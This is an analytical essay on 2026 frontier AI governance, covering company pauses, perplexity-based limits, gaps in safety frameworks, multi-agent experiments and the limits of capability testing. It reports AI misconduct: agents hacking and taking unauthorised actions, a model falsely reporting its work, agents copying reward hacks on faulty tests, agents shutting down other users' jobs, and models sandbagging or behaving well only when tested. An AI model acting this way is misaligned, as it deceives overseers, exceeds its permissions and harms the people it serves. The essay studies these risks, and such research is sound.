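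Amodei considers stopping development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also defends Anthropic's place at the front, saying that a leader can do more to pull other developers towards better practices, although he accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade if the leader's practices are still far from adequate, because rivals are drawn into competing on speed as well as on practices. He would like Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant developer joined it. The question is fair, because the collective action argument explains a company's behaviour only if the company would prefer a joint slowdown. If Amodei would turn down a long pause that everyone accepted, rivals are only part of the reason Anthropic does not stop.

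### What the companies held back in 2026

Anthropic held the finished Claude Mythos model back from general users from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that the delay probably lost the company much of its several-month lead, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches. After two incidents in July, in one of which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions, Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

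OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, at what Altman and Brockman call "a real competitive cost". On 28 September it also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version of the model it had released at the start of the month. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the new version was more deceptive than its predecessor in tests. It sometimes gave a false account of what it had done and tended to go beyond its instructions without checking. Anthropic launched a new model, Sonnet 5.5, on the day OpenAI shelved Astra.

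The last of these decisions came with Amodei's second essay. Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Amodei said that no incident prompted the delay and that he would extend it if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company is moving more than 100 employees to safety projects and setting up more secure computing clusters (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). It has also paused the release of new frontier models to the general public (Scripps News). After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using that model to make future models more capable. Work on safety and security is exempt.

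The claim that no developer can hold back alone is therefore false if taken literally. Investors did not obviously react badly to Anthropic's delay either. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay because, according to Tech Trenches, index funds had to buy the stock that day and Anthropic had already told investors in October that it was postponing the training run by more than a month.

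Several of the pauses are also limited tests of whether a developer can hold back alone. A company whose agents have just broken into other people's computers has good reasons to stop for a while, whatever its rivals do. OpenAI was facing a lawsuit from Florida's attorney general, who had asked a court to stop the company from deploying new models without outside checks. The pretraining delay is a better test because Amodei says it was not a response to any incident, but Anthropic is the only source for the original date.

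Anthropic kept making progress during the delay. Smaller research projects continued and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a Chinese-language account of the two companies' proposals. Anthropic had also released new versions of Fable and Mythos three weeks before the essay. Charts it published in December show three unreleased models, dated August, September and November. The November model scores well above Fable 5.2, the best model on sale, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The 14-day wait sets researchers back less than it may seem to, since they can keep using the previous model and go without only the new one's improvements for two weeks.

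How far a developer falls back by pausing alone depends mostly on how long it pauses. Amodei says that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and usually six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If a developer with a three-month lead stops for six weeks while its rivals carry on, it keeps half the lead, but if it stops for a year, it ends up nine months behind. Karnofsky feared a pause that might last years, and nothing that happened in 2026 shows that a company could survive one.

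The delays weaken the case for dropping the pause commitment altogether. Anthropic could have promised a short pause, for example of up to three months whenever a model crossed a threshold, while outsiders examined its safeguards. That would have been about as large a sacrifice as holding back Mythos, which the company chose to do anyway. A short pause would not allow enough time to build defences against states, but it would give everyone else some warning, and the company could not choose a convenient moment for it.

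### A limit for everyone

If companies can pause only briefly on their own, the obvious next step is to agree on a longer pause. *Coordinated Pausing*, an older paper from GovAI, proposed that whenever one developer's model failed a test for dangerous abilities, the other developers should be told and should also pause related work, resuming only after they had put adequate precautions in place. One difficulty is that competition law may treat an agreement between rivals to slow down as collusion. UA.News reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal.

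In OpenAI's proposal, Altman and Brockman want companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and to go past each limit only after showing that their safeguards are sufficient. They think the test for the first limit should be whether people can still monitor what models are doing. They write that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future.

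Developers need a common measure to set a shared limit. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes perplexity in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens and gives a probability to each possible next one. Its loss on a token is *−ln p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The average loss over a long text is the model's log-perplexity, which developers also call pretraining loss. Lower scores are better, and a model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score about 0.69.

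GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's internal code, and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model that scored about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further surprises between 0.68 and 0.70, and says nobody knows what they will be. That is his main argument for the measure, because a test for a particular danger can't detect an ability that nobody thought to test for. He suggests that developers promise not to cross a certain score until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

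The proposal would partly address both earlier worries. A published score would give rivals some of the information they need in an assurance game, and a fixed limit would not rise each time somebody released a riskier model. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. If the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, the missing penalty is the most important of these gaps.

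The measure has problems too. Companies test on different text, and Microsoft's AI chief says their scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki admits this, and also that the measure misses gains from later training. The missed gains are the main objection in Anthropic's reply of 4 December, Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he thinks loss alone makes a poor limit.

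His evidence includes a comparison of four OpenAI models on loss and on a general ability index that Anthropic uses internally. The figures come from *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the reply by IT之家.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A pretraining loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the most capable of the four, because reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. Kaplan expects that a limit on loss alone would push developers to rely even more on reinforcement learning, and therefore on rewards that a model may learn to game.

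Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, measured by perplexity, OpenAI hardly advanced between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. He still thinks the figures are useful, and so does a METR employee he quotes. The employee considers perplexity a much better basis for pacing AI development than computing power, because developers keep getting more ability out of each unit of computation. Anthropic says it trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations each, and some with far fewer.

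Kaplan wants to combine tests of a model's abilities after all training is finished, direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and figures on how much AI is speeding up research. Under his proposal, developers would also wait before using a new model internally to build its successor, and outside evaluators would work inside each company. This combination is harder to game than a single score, but it is also harder for rivals to check from outside, so much would depend on the evaluators. Mowshowitz says developers are already giving evaluators less than the employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets from one another.

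## Which societal risks the frameworks leave out

Developers promise to hold back only for the dangers they have listed, and the lists are short. The table compares five of the best-known frameworks. "Yes" means the framework sets some threshold or limit for the danger. Meta's and xAI's columns describe the versions that METR compared in December 2025.

| Danger | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (April 2026) | Meta (2025) | xAI (2025) |
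|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Cyberattacks | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Automated AI research | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Loss of control | yes | research only | lower level only | no | yes |
| Manipulation | no | no | yes, exploratory | no | no |

Only biological and chemical weapons appear in all five frameworks. OpenAI has no threshold for loss of control, but it studies related abilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself or resist shutdown, as "research categories" that might get thresholds later. Google DeepMind has a "tracked" level for loss of control, which triggers milder measures than a full threshold. A model reaches this level when it is stealthy enough, and aware enough of its own situation, that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

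### What developers added and removed

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had a threshold for persuasion. The company dropped it in April 2025, saying that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". It still bans the use of its products for political manipulation and investigates influence operations. In the same revision, it moved nuclear and radiological weapons to the research categories. OpenAI explained that much of the relevant knowledge is classified, so nobody can fully study the danger outside a classified setting, and that fissile material is hard to get. The difficulty of measuring the danger may be a good reason for not having a test, but it does not reduce the danger.

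Five months later, Google DeepMind did the opposite, adding a threshold for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, say this builds on the company's research into how AI manipulates people. Google asks for only moderate security at this threshold, partly because it expects the harm to come slowly and society to have its own defences. Google and OpenAI both think society has to provide much of the protection, but only Google concluded that it should keep testing for the danger under its framework.

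Anthropic shortened its list in February 2026. Earlier versions covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, and named cyber operations as a danger to investigate, though without a threshold. The rewritten policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons only, and no longer includes the cyber passage. Anthropic describes the new version as a comprehensive rewrite in the policy's change log, but gives no reason there for either removal. The policy says that it is not meant to be comprehensive, and that Anthropic's rules for users and its research on societal impacts deal with other concerns.

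Anthropic held back Claude Mythos because it was worried about hacking, even though its framework omits that risk. Developers can act on dangers their frameworks leave out, but outsiders then have no written rule to compare the decision with.

### The EU's list

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
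- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation.

Of the five frameworks in the table, only Google DeepMind's has some kind of threshold for all four risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its compliance document of May 2026, also covers all four. OpenAI therefore assesses manipulation again, but under a different document from the one it still calls the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

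The code also calls on signatories to look for other systemic risks, under the headings of public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Its examples include the concentration of power and threats to economic security, democratic processes and public mental health. A developer has considerable freedom to decide which of these other risks its model poses, but it cannot leave out any of the four mandatory risks.

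### Harms without a threshold

None of the five frameworks has a threshold for job loss, concentration of economic or political power, dependence on a few suppliers, erosion of public knowledge, or the effects of many AI systems interacting. The International AI Safety Report classes some of these, such as job loss, as "systemic risks".

OpenAI's criteria for tracking a danger help explain why the frameworks leave out some societal risks. Suppose a model put two million people out of work for two years, and each lost $60,000 a year. The total loss would be $240 billion, which is large enough to count as severe under OpenAI's definition, although employers and their customers would gain some of what the workers lost. But no test before release can show who will lose a job, so OpenAI could not measure the danger as its criteria require. The harm would also fail the requirement to be immediate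 or irreversible, since governments can retrain people or pay them benefits. A slow loss of political power might be irreversible, but it would still fail the measurement requirement. The criteria favor sudden disasters that a laboratory can test for, so most slow harms would fail them, however large.

A few passages come close to covering the missing risks. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is partly about "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". At that threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers restrict what their own staff, "up to and including the company's CEO", can do with a model. This is the clearest protection in any of the five frameworks against a small group using AI to seize power, but it is a recommendation for the industry rather than a promise from Anthropic.

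Google DeepMind mentions "structural risks" from automated research but gives them no threshold of their own. Its manipulation threshold covers people who use a model to mislead others on a large scale, which is only part of the danger to public knowledge. Public knowledge could also decline without anyone trying to mislead others, if people stopped checking AI output.

The frameworks also leave out supplier dependence. A developer could release a model that falls below every threshold and then sell it to most of a country's hospitals, and no framework would require the developer to reconsider the model's safety as more hospitals adopted it.

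### How cheating spreads between agents

Of the risks the frameworks leave out, interaction between AI agents has the best experimental evidence. Most safety tests give one model a task and record what it does. In use, though, models increasingly read the work of other AI agents, and may do things around them that they rarely do alone. OpenAI's framework requires tests of agent systems that advance the frontier, but those tests are for the dangerous abilities it tracks, and most of what goes wrong between agents requires no special ability.

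In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Vaid told agents not to write code to fool particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not do the task as specified. An agent cheated if it made its code pass the faulty test anyway, for instance by returning the test's wrong answer. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, about four-fifths of them on a single OpenAI model.

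When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then let agents read a record that showed their teammates' code and marked it as accepted if it passed the tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

A rough calculation with these figures shows how much a test of one agent can understate cheating in a group. If sixteen agents each have an independent 7% chance of cheating in the first round, the chance that at least one does is *1 − 0.93^16*, or about 69%. If they all then read the record, the expected share who cheat in the second round is *0.69 × 94% + 0.31 × 4%*, or about 66%. For a team of four, it is 27%. A developer that tested only a single agent would report 7% for either team.

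Vaid's real teams started worse than this. A third of their agents cheated in the first round, before there was any work to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which said the system accepted code that passed the visible tests.

Rejecting cheats only partly prevented other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. Acceptance seems to work as permission, but even a rejected cheat shows other agents how to get past the faulty test. A warning from an honest agent worked much better if it came before the system accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, compared with 82% when the system had already accepted it.

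Vaid also planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, it reached only 12%. The habit did not last in these networks, as all 3,055 agents followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so it would be rash to conclude that one company has solved the problem.

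### When nobody is responsible for the whole

Agents can also do harm together without any of them breaking a rule. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a project manager and eight programmers all ran on the same Claude model. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient, where each patient treated cost $4,000 and each one discharged cost $500.

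The two goals conflict by design. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating 27 of them and nobody else would already cost an average of $1,445. The experiment therefore measures which goal the agents give up.

Teams mostly gave up more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for a single agent. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about one point with Sonnet 4.6. Stronger models did not consistently make worse teams, however. In a second task, agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer could not have predicted either result from how the model behaved on its own or from how its teams did on the other task.

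Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the program. They were less likely to test the whole program, notice that it would miss sick patients, or try to fix it. Controlling for those three behaviours reduced the average gap across the models from 24 points to 4. The explanation fit the news recommender less well.

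The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and have the manager write down what safety required. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did a group chat.

### When agents work for different people

A company can appoint a safety lead for its own team of agents, but agents that belong to different people have no common manager. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) ran 77 scenarios in which several users' agents shared a scarce resource, such as a clinic's calendar or a delivery order with a spending cap, and compared these groups with a single agent that acted for everybody.

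In one setting, agents acting for four to sixteen researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result when they could message one another and 7% when they could not, while a single shared agent achieved 64%. Larger groups often stalled. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of agents took any action in groups of four, but only 10% did in groups of sixteen.

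Agents running on OpenAI's models and Alibaba's Qwen shut down or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Agents running on Opus 5 never did this. Runs with such interference usually scored higher overall, so the total score would have made it look like good coordination.

Some failures had simple causes. When agents placed a group order, one user's request nearly always went out to the agent placing it, but that agent saw the request before ordering only about half to two-thirds of the time. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders with a check that made the agent read its messages first. This fixed 73% of the Opus 5 failures, compared with 46% for simply trying again. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the separate Opus 5 agents from 71% to 95%, above the shared agent's 84%.

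### How far the simulations carry over

All three studies put agents in difficult situations by design. Vaid used tests that no honest program could pass and planted the first cheat in most experiments. Srinivasan and colleagues chose goals that no program could meet at the same time, and Paliskara and colleagues chose resources too small for everyone. This is a sensible way to test whether something can happen, but it provides little evidence of how often it does. The agents working together also mostly ran on the same model, whereas agents in the wider economy will come from several developers and may copy one another less or misunderstand one another more.

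The harm was also small, amounting to dishonest code, a dangerous medical program that nobody used and a wasted computing budget. Nobody has tested the whole sequence that would lead from there to a failure across society: similar behaviour would have to appear in important systems and spread before anyone noticed, and the usual fixes would have to be missing.

There is much stronger evidence for the more modest finding that how a model behaves alone is a poor guide to how it behaves in a group. This finding appeared in three different study designs and with models from more than one company. It is enough to show that a framework based on tests of single models has a gap. A developer could close part of the gap by testing teams of its own agents before release, but this is expensive. A team of Opus 5 agents uses about 3.4 billion tokens to go once through the 74 scenarios that Paliskara and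 colleagues plan to publish. A developer also can't test its model against its rivals' unreleased models unless those rivals cooperate.

### Whose job it is

OpenAI's argument about persuasion is stronger when applied to jobs. If one developer withheld a model because it would replace clerks, employers could buy a similar one from another developer. Most people would also not want a company to decide how much unemployment their country should accept. That decision belongs to elected governments, and a company that made it would be taking on a great deal of political power. A framework that tried to cover every social effect of AI might also cover the most lethal ones badly.

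Critics think this gives developers too little responsibility. Fortune (2025) reported that some specifically criticized OpenAI for removing persuasion when it revised its framework. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts that persuasion needs a response from society but argues that this does not relieve OpenAI of responsibility. He seems right about persuasion. OpenAI had already written a threshold for it, and Google DeepMind has one now, so a developer can evidently do something about it before release. Outsiders can rarely test a model that early, so if the developer does not check for this risk, probably nobody will.

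Supplier dependence shows how a risk can end up being no one's responsibility. Suppose four-fifths of a country's hospitals bought software that ran on the same model. Each hospital would know about its own software, and the health regulator would know about the hospitals. Only the developer would be well placed to see that so many hospitals depended on one model, and its framework would give it no reason to check. The claim that companies cannot measure such risks is weak here, because a developer could learn a lot from its own customer list.

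Developers can also measure some of the effect on work. Vaid cites a study by Anthropic's researchers that found that 37.2% of the Claude conversations they examined concerned computer and mathematical occupations. A labour ministry would find it hard to collect such figures without the company's help, though they are far from a forecast of job losses.

Separating the job of measuring a risk from the job of deciding how much of it to accept would resolve much of the dispute. A framework could commit a developer to report how heavily hospitals, banks and power companies rely on its models, which kinds of work people hand over to them, and how its agents behave in teams. The developer could give the commercially sensitive parts to regulators in confidence. Governments would then decide whether to act on jobs or supplier dependence. The developer can both test for manipulation and for how its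 own agents behave in teams, and change the model in response, so its framework should also set thresholds and safeguards for these two risks.

Concentration of power fits this division less well, because the developer might be the one gaining power. Anthropic recommends internal controls that would stop even a chief executive from misusing a model, and only the developer can build them. But Anthropic's chief executive helps approve its Risk Reports, so someone who does not answer to the chief executive would have to check that the controls work.

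## Whether tests can tell when a model has become dangerous

Even for the dangers on its list, a developer strengthens its safeguards only once it decides that a model has reached a capability threshold or that it can no longer rule this out. Developers used to base that decision mostly on tests. By 2026 the strongest models passed so many of them that developers had to rely on other evidence, including surveys of their own staff and forecasts about models they had not yet built.

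### How a test is built

Testers use the threat scenario to list what the attacker could not do alone, write tasks that need those abilities, and decide what counts as success. They then compare the model's best performance with how people do on the same tasks. Without this comparison, a score of 70% could mean that the model is highly capable or that the tasks are easy.

METR's best-known test measures general ability at software work rather than one danger, but its design is similar. METR gives models a large set of tasks that people have also done, and rates each task's difficulty by how long people took. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. A simple way to describe the results is

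*p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)*

where *p* is the model's chance of success at a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the time horizon, and *k* sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 12 hours and *k* is 1, the model completes 92% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks. For 80% reliability, its limit is three hours.

In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, *h*, at 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). To locate *h*, testers need tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it passes, but Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. METR (2026) had already said in January that the latest models could do nearly everything in its test set, a problem testers call saturation.

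METR has since added much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that on these tasks, public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours and time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

### Abilities that testers miss

A test shows only what the testers managed to get the model to do. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task one time in ten, testers who try once will probably see it fail, while an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of at least one success. An attacker with better prompts or tools can also succeed where testers failed. OpenAI sensibly treats test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, but a lower bound doesn't show how much more capable the model is.

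A model might also do badly on a test on purpose. When METR examined GPT-5 in 2025, it used an AI system to read the model's written reasoning for signs of this. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming, though the same check found many cases of it cheating. METR also had OpenAI answer a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading. These checks work only if the model writes down its real reasoning and the company answers honestly.

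A related problem is that models now recognise more often when they are being tested. This doesn't change the results for a model that behaves well everywhere, but a model that would misbehave in real use can hide this by behaving well whenever it suspects a test. Test results are therefore least reliable for the models that developers most need to identify, and lowering every model's score by the same amount can't correct this.

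### Biology: from the quiz to the laboratory

A third problem is that a model may contain the knowledge needed for a task without being able to help anyone carry it out. This left Anthropic in its "zone of ambiguity" over biology, where quick tests could show neither that the risk was low nor that it was high.

A test reveals little about danger if most harmless models pass it too, as some invented figures show. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model could really help an amateur make a weapon, and that 95% of models with this ability pass a quiz. If only 10% of harmless models pass, a pass should raise the developer's estimate from 20% to 70%, but if 90% of them pass, it should raise the estimate only to 21%. The quiz therefore stopped being useful once nearly every frontier model passed it.

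Language models were already outperforming experts on written tests of laboratory protocols and troubleshooting, but such tests do not measure manual skill or whether a beginner can get good advice from a model and use it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a preregistered randomised trial of 153 novices in a real laboratory, some of whom had help from mid-2025 models. Independent judges assessed the results. The help made no significant difference to whether novices completed a core set of tasks.

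This is good evidence that the written tests overstated how much those models could help a beginner, but weaker evidence that the models didn't help at all. If the novices were split evenly and 5% of those without AI succeeded, a trial of this size would usually miss an increase to 10% among those with AI, even though doubling an attacker's chance of success would double the risk. We also can't learn much from the trial about people with laboratory training, who may lack a piece of knowledge rather than practice.

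The study also cannot show that later models are safe. A large effect would have been evidence that newer models are dangerous too, since they are rarely less capable. Because the study found no large effect, somebody has to repeat it for each generation of models.

### Results that arrive late

Laboratory trials are slow compared with how fast models improve. If ability doubles every *d* months, the newest models at the end of an *m*-month study are *2^(m/d)* times as capable as the ones it tested. With METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, ability doubles 2.5 times during a nine-month study, so the newest models at the end are about 5.7 times as capable as those tested.

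The table also uses two estimates of progress since 2023, which METR published in January 2026. They differ because METR had changed its set of tasks.

| Delay | Doubling every 5.4 months (old tasks) | Every 4.3 months (revised tasks) | Every 3.6 months (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5× | 1.6× | 1.8× |
| 6 months | 2.2× | 2.6× | 3.2× |
| 9 months | 3.2× | 4.3× | 5.7× |
| 17 months | 8.9× | 15× | 26× |

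The last row covers roughly the time from the models in the biology trial to those of December 2026. Time horizons measure software work, where a computer can check the answer. Progress at a laboratory bench may be much slower, and nobody has a comparable doubling time for biology. The row therefore does not mean that today's models are 26 times as useful to someone making a pathogen.

By the same arithmetic, a developer would have to start a nine-month study when models had about 18% of the dangerous ability in order to finish before the models reached the threshold. The study would probably find nothing at that stage, and the developer would have to extrapolate. Clearer evidence would come too late, so a developer that wants to be safe has to act on ambiguous results.

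### A chain of claims

When tests cannot settle whether a model is dangerous, the developer has to make an argument, and the evidence for it can be thin. Anthropic's first Risk Report, in February 2026, concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. Most of the relevant tests were saturated, so the conclusion relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Even if all 16 had agreed and were a random sample, about one in six of their colleagues could have disagreed. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

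The next report came out on 14 August and covers models up to 15 July, including Model 2, which only Anthropic's staff use. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". In Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a critical reading, the argument for that rating starts by dividing misalignment into three kinds: misalignment that Anthropic knows about, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour widely, and unknown misalignment that appears only in certain situations. The total risk is then

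*R = Σ pᵢ × hᵢ × mᵢ*

where, for each kind *i*, *p* is the chance that it exists, *h* is the expected harm if it does, and *m* is the share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent. The formula is true by definition. The argument depends on the claims that Anthropic uses to keep each term small, which the table sets beside Mowshowitz's main objections.

| Anthropic's claim | Objection |
|---|---|
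| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities | The evidence comes from tests, which a covert model might fool |
| 2. Known misalignment will do little expected harm | Reasonable, but only if smaller harms do not count |
| 3. Severe, widespread misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely | Probably true, but models that recognise tests weaken the evidence |
| 4. Unknown misalignment limited to certain situations will do little expected harm | The support is mostly Anthropic's experience so far |
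| 5. Safeguards would probably stop a catastrophe from known or situational misalignment | This assumes that a model planning one would get caught at least once |
| 6. They are somewhat likely to stop one from widespread misalignment | If nobody had noticed the problem, nobody would have guarded against it |
| 7. The list of dangerous scenarios is good enough | Ruling out eight scenarios does not rule out a ninth |

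Taken together, the claims imply a very low risk, but Anthropic settled on "low" because it was uncertain about them.

Claim 1 is the weakest part of the argument because so much else depends on it. Anthropic's evidence for it is that its models are bad at reasoning without writing it down, at leaving things out of their written reasoning, and at disguising what they do. Anthropic acknowledges that it could be wrong about this, and that many of the other claims would then fail.

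Suppose Anthropic is 95% sure of Claim 1, and that the yearly risk is 1 in 100,000 if the claim is true and 1 in 1,000 if it is false. These figures are invented. The overall risk is *0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.05 × 0.001*, or about 1 in 17,000, and 84% of it comes from the possibility that the claim is false. More evidence for the other claims would barely change the total if that evidence assumed Claim 1 was true. Anthropic would learn more from evidence that doesn't depend on the model's behaviour in tests, for example by examining the computations inside the model.

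Mowshowitz also doubts that Anthropic would notice a misbehaving model, since the company discovered only in a later review that some of its tests had given models unintended access to the internet. The August report disclosed a similar lapse, in which Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* puts the number of these chats at 133 million. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), by the blog ai.rud.is, notes that Anthropic then revised its earlier rating of that risk. No test of the model could have revealed the lapse, because the fault was in how the company used the model.

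In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that the obvious complaint about arguments of this kind is that a company can always come up with one it finds convincing. But he came to value the reports because Anthropic disclosed alarming things it could have kept quiet. If Anthropic had said only that a model had passed its tests, readers would have learned nothing about Claim 1 or the filters.

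### A threshold for the pace of research

Anthropic's handling of automated AI research shows how far this shift from testing to judgement can go. Its older policy set a threshold at a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. A developer can at least try to test for that by giving the model such a researcher's tasks. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, though it acknowledged that a crossing was hard to rule out, and two weeks later it rewrote the policy.

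Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the July version offers two ways to reach the threshold. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second, kept from the April version, is a doubling in the pace of progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. Further acceleration must also look likely, and Anthropic can either observe the doubling or expect it.

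The new definition is closer to the underlying fear that AI will improve faster than people can keep it safe. But the pace of progress depends on the whole company, so no test of a single model can show whether Anthropic has doubled it.

Even the tests that feed into the judgement give conflicting results. On Anthropic's index of general ability, which combines many benchmarks, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, or about a month of progress. On a test of how well models could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, below the older Mythos Preview's 54.8%. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal research and did not work on some of its general skills.

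### Twice as fast

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on 11 weeks at the company from August to October, estimates that progress there has roughly doubled in speed. The main figure is that scores on Anthropic's index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That interval includes the threshold of 2.

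METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If this means 80% of the added speed, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, and AI would have multiplied that by only about 1.6. Anthropic's policy compares its pace with the pace it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress it made without such help. Whether progress has "doubled" therefore depends partly on the baseline.

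Staff reported much larger gains. In informal polls, those using the newest internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, but it does not contradict the 1.9. If AI speeds up a share *f* of the work by a factor of *k* and leaves the rest alone, the whole goes faster by

*S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)*

With *k* = 12, an overall speed-up of 1.9 requires an *f* of only about 52%. The slow half of the work then limits the overall speed-up, and progress could speed up sharply if AI learned to do that half too. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next year, though it was not confident.

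The best argument that these figures overstate what models can do is that they come from tasks with clear right answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that data from real work inside OpenAI and Google show much less ability than METR's chart implies, and that the gap is widening.

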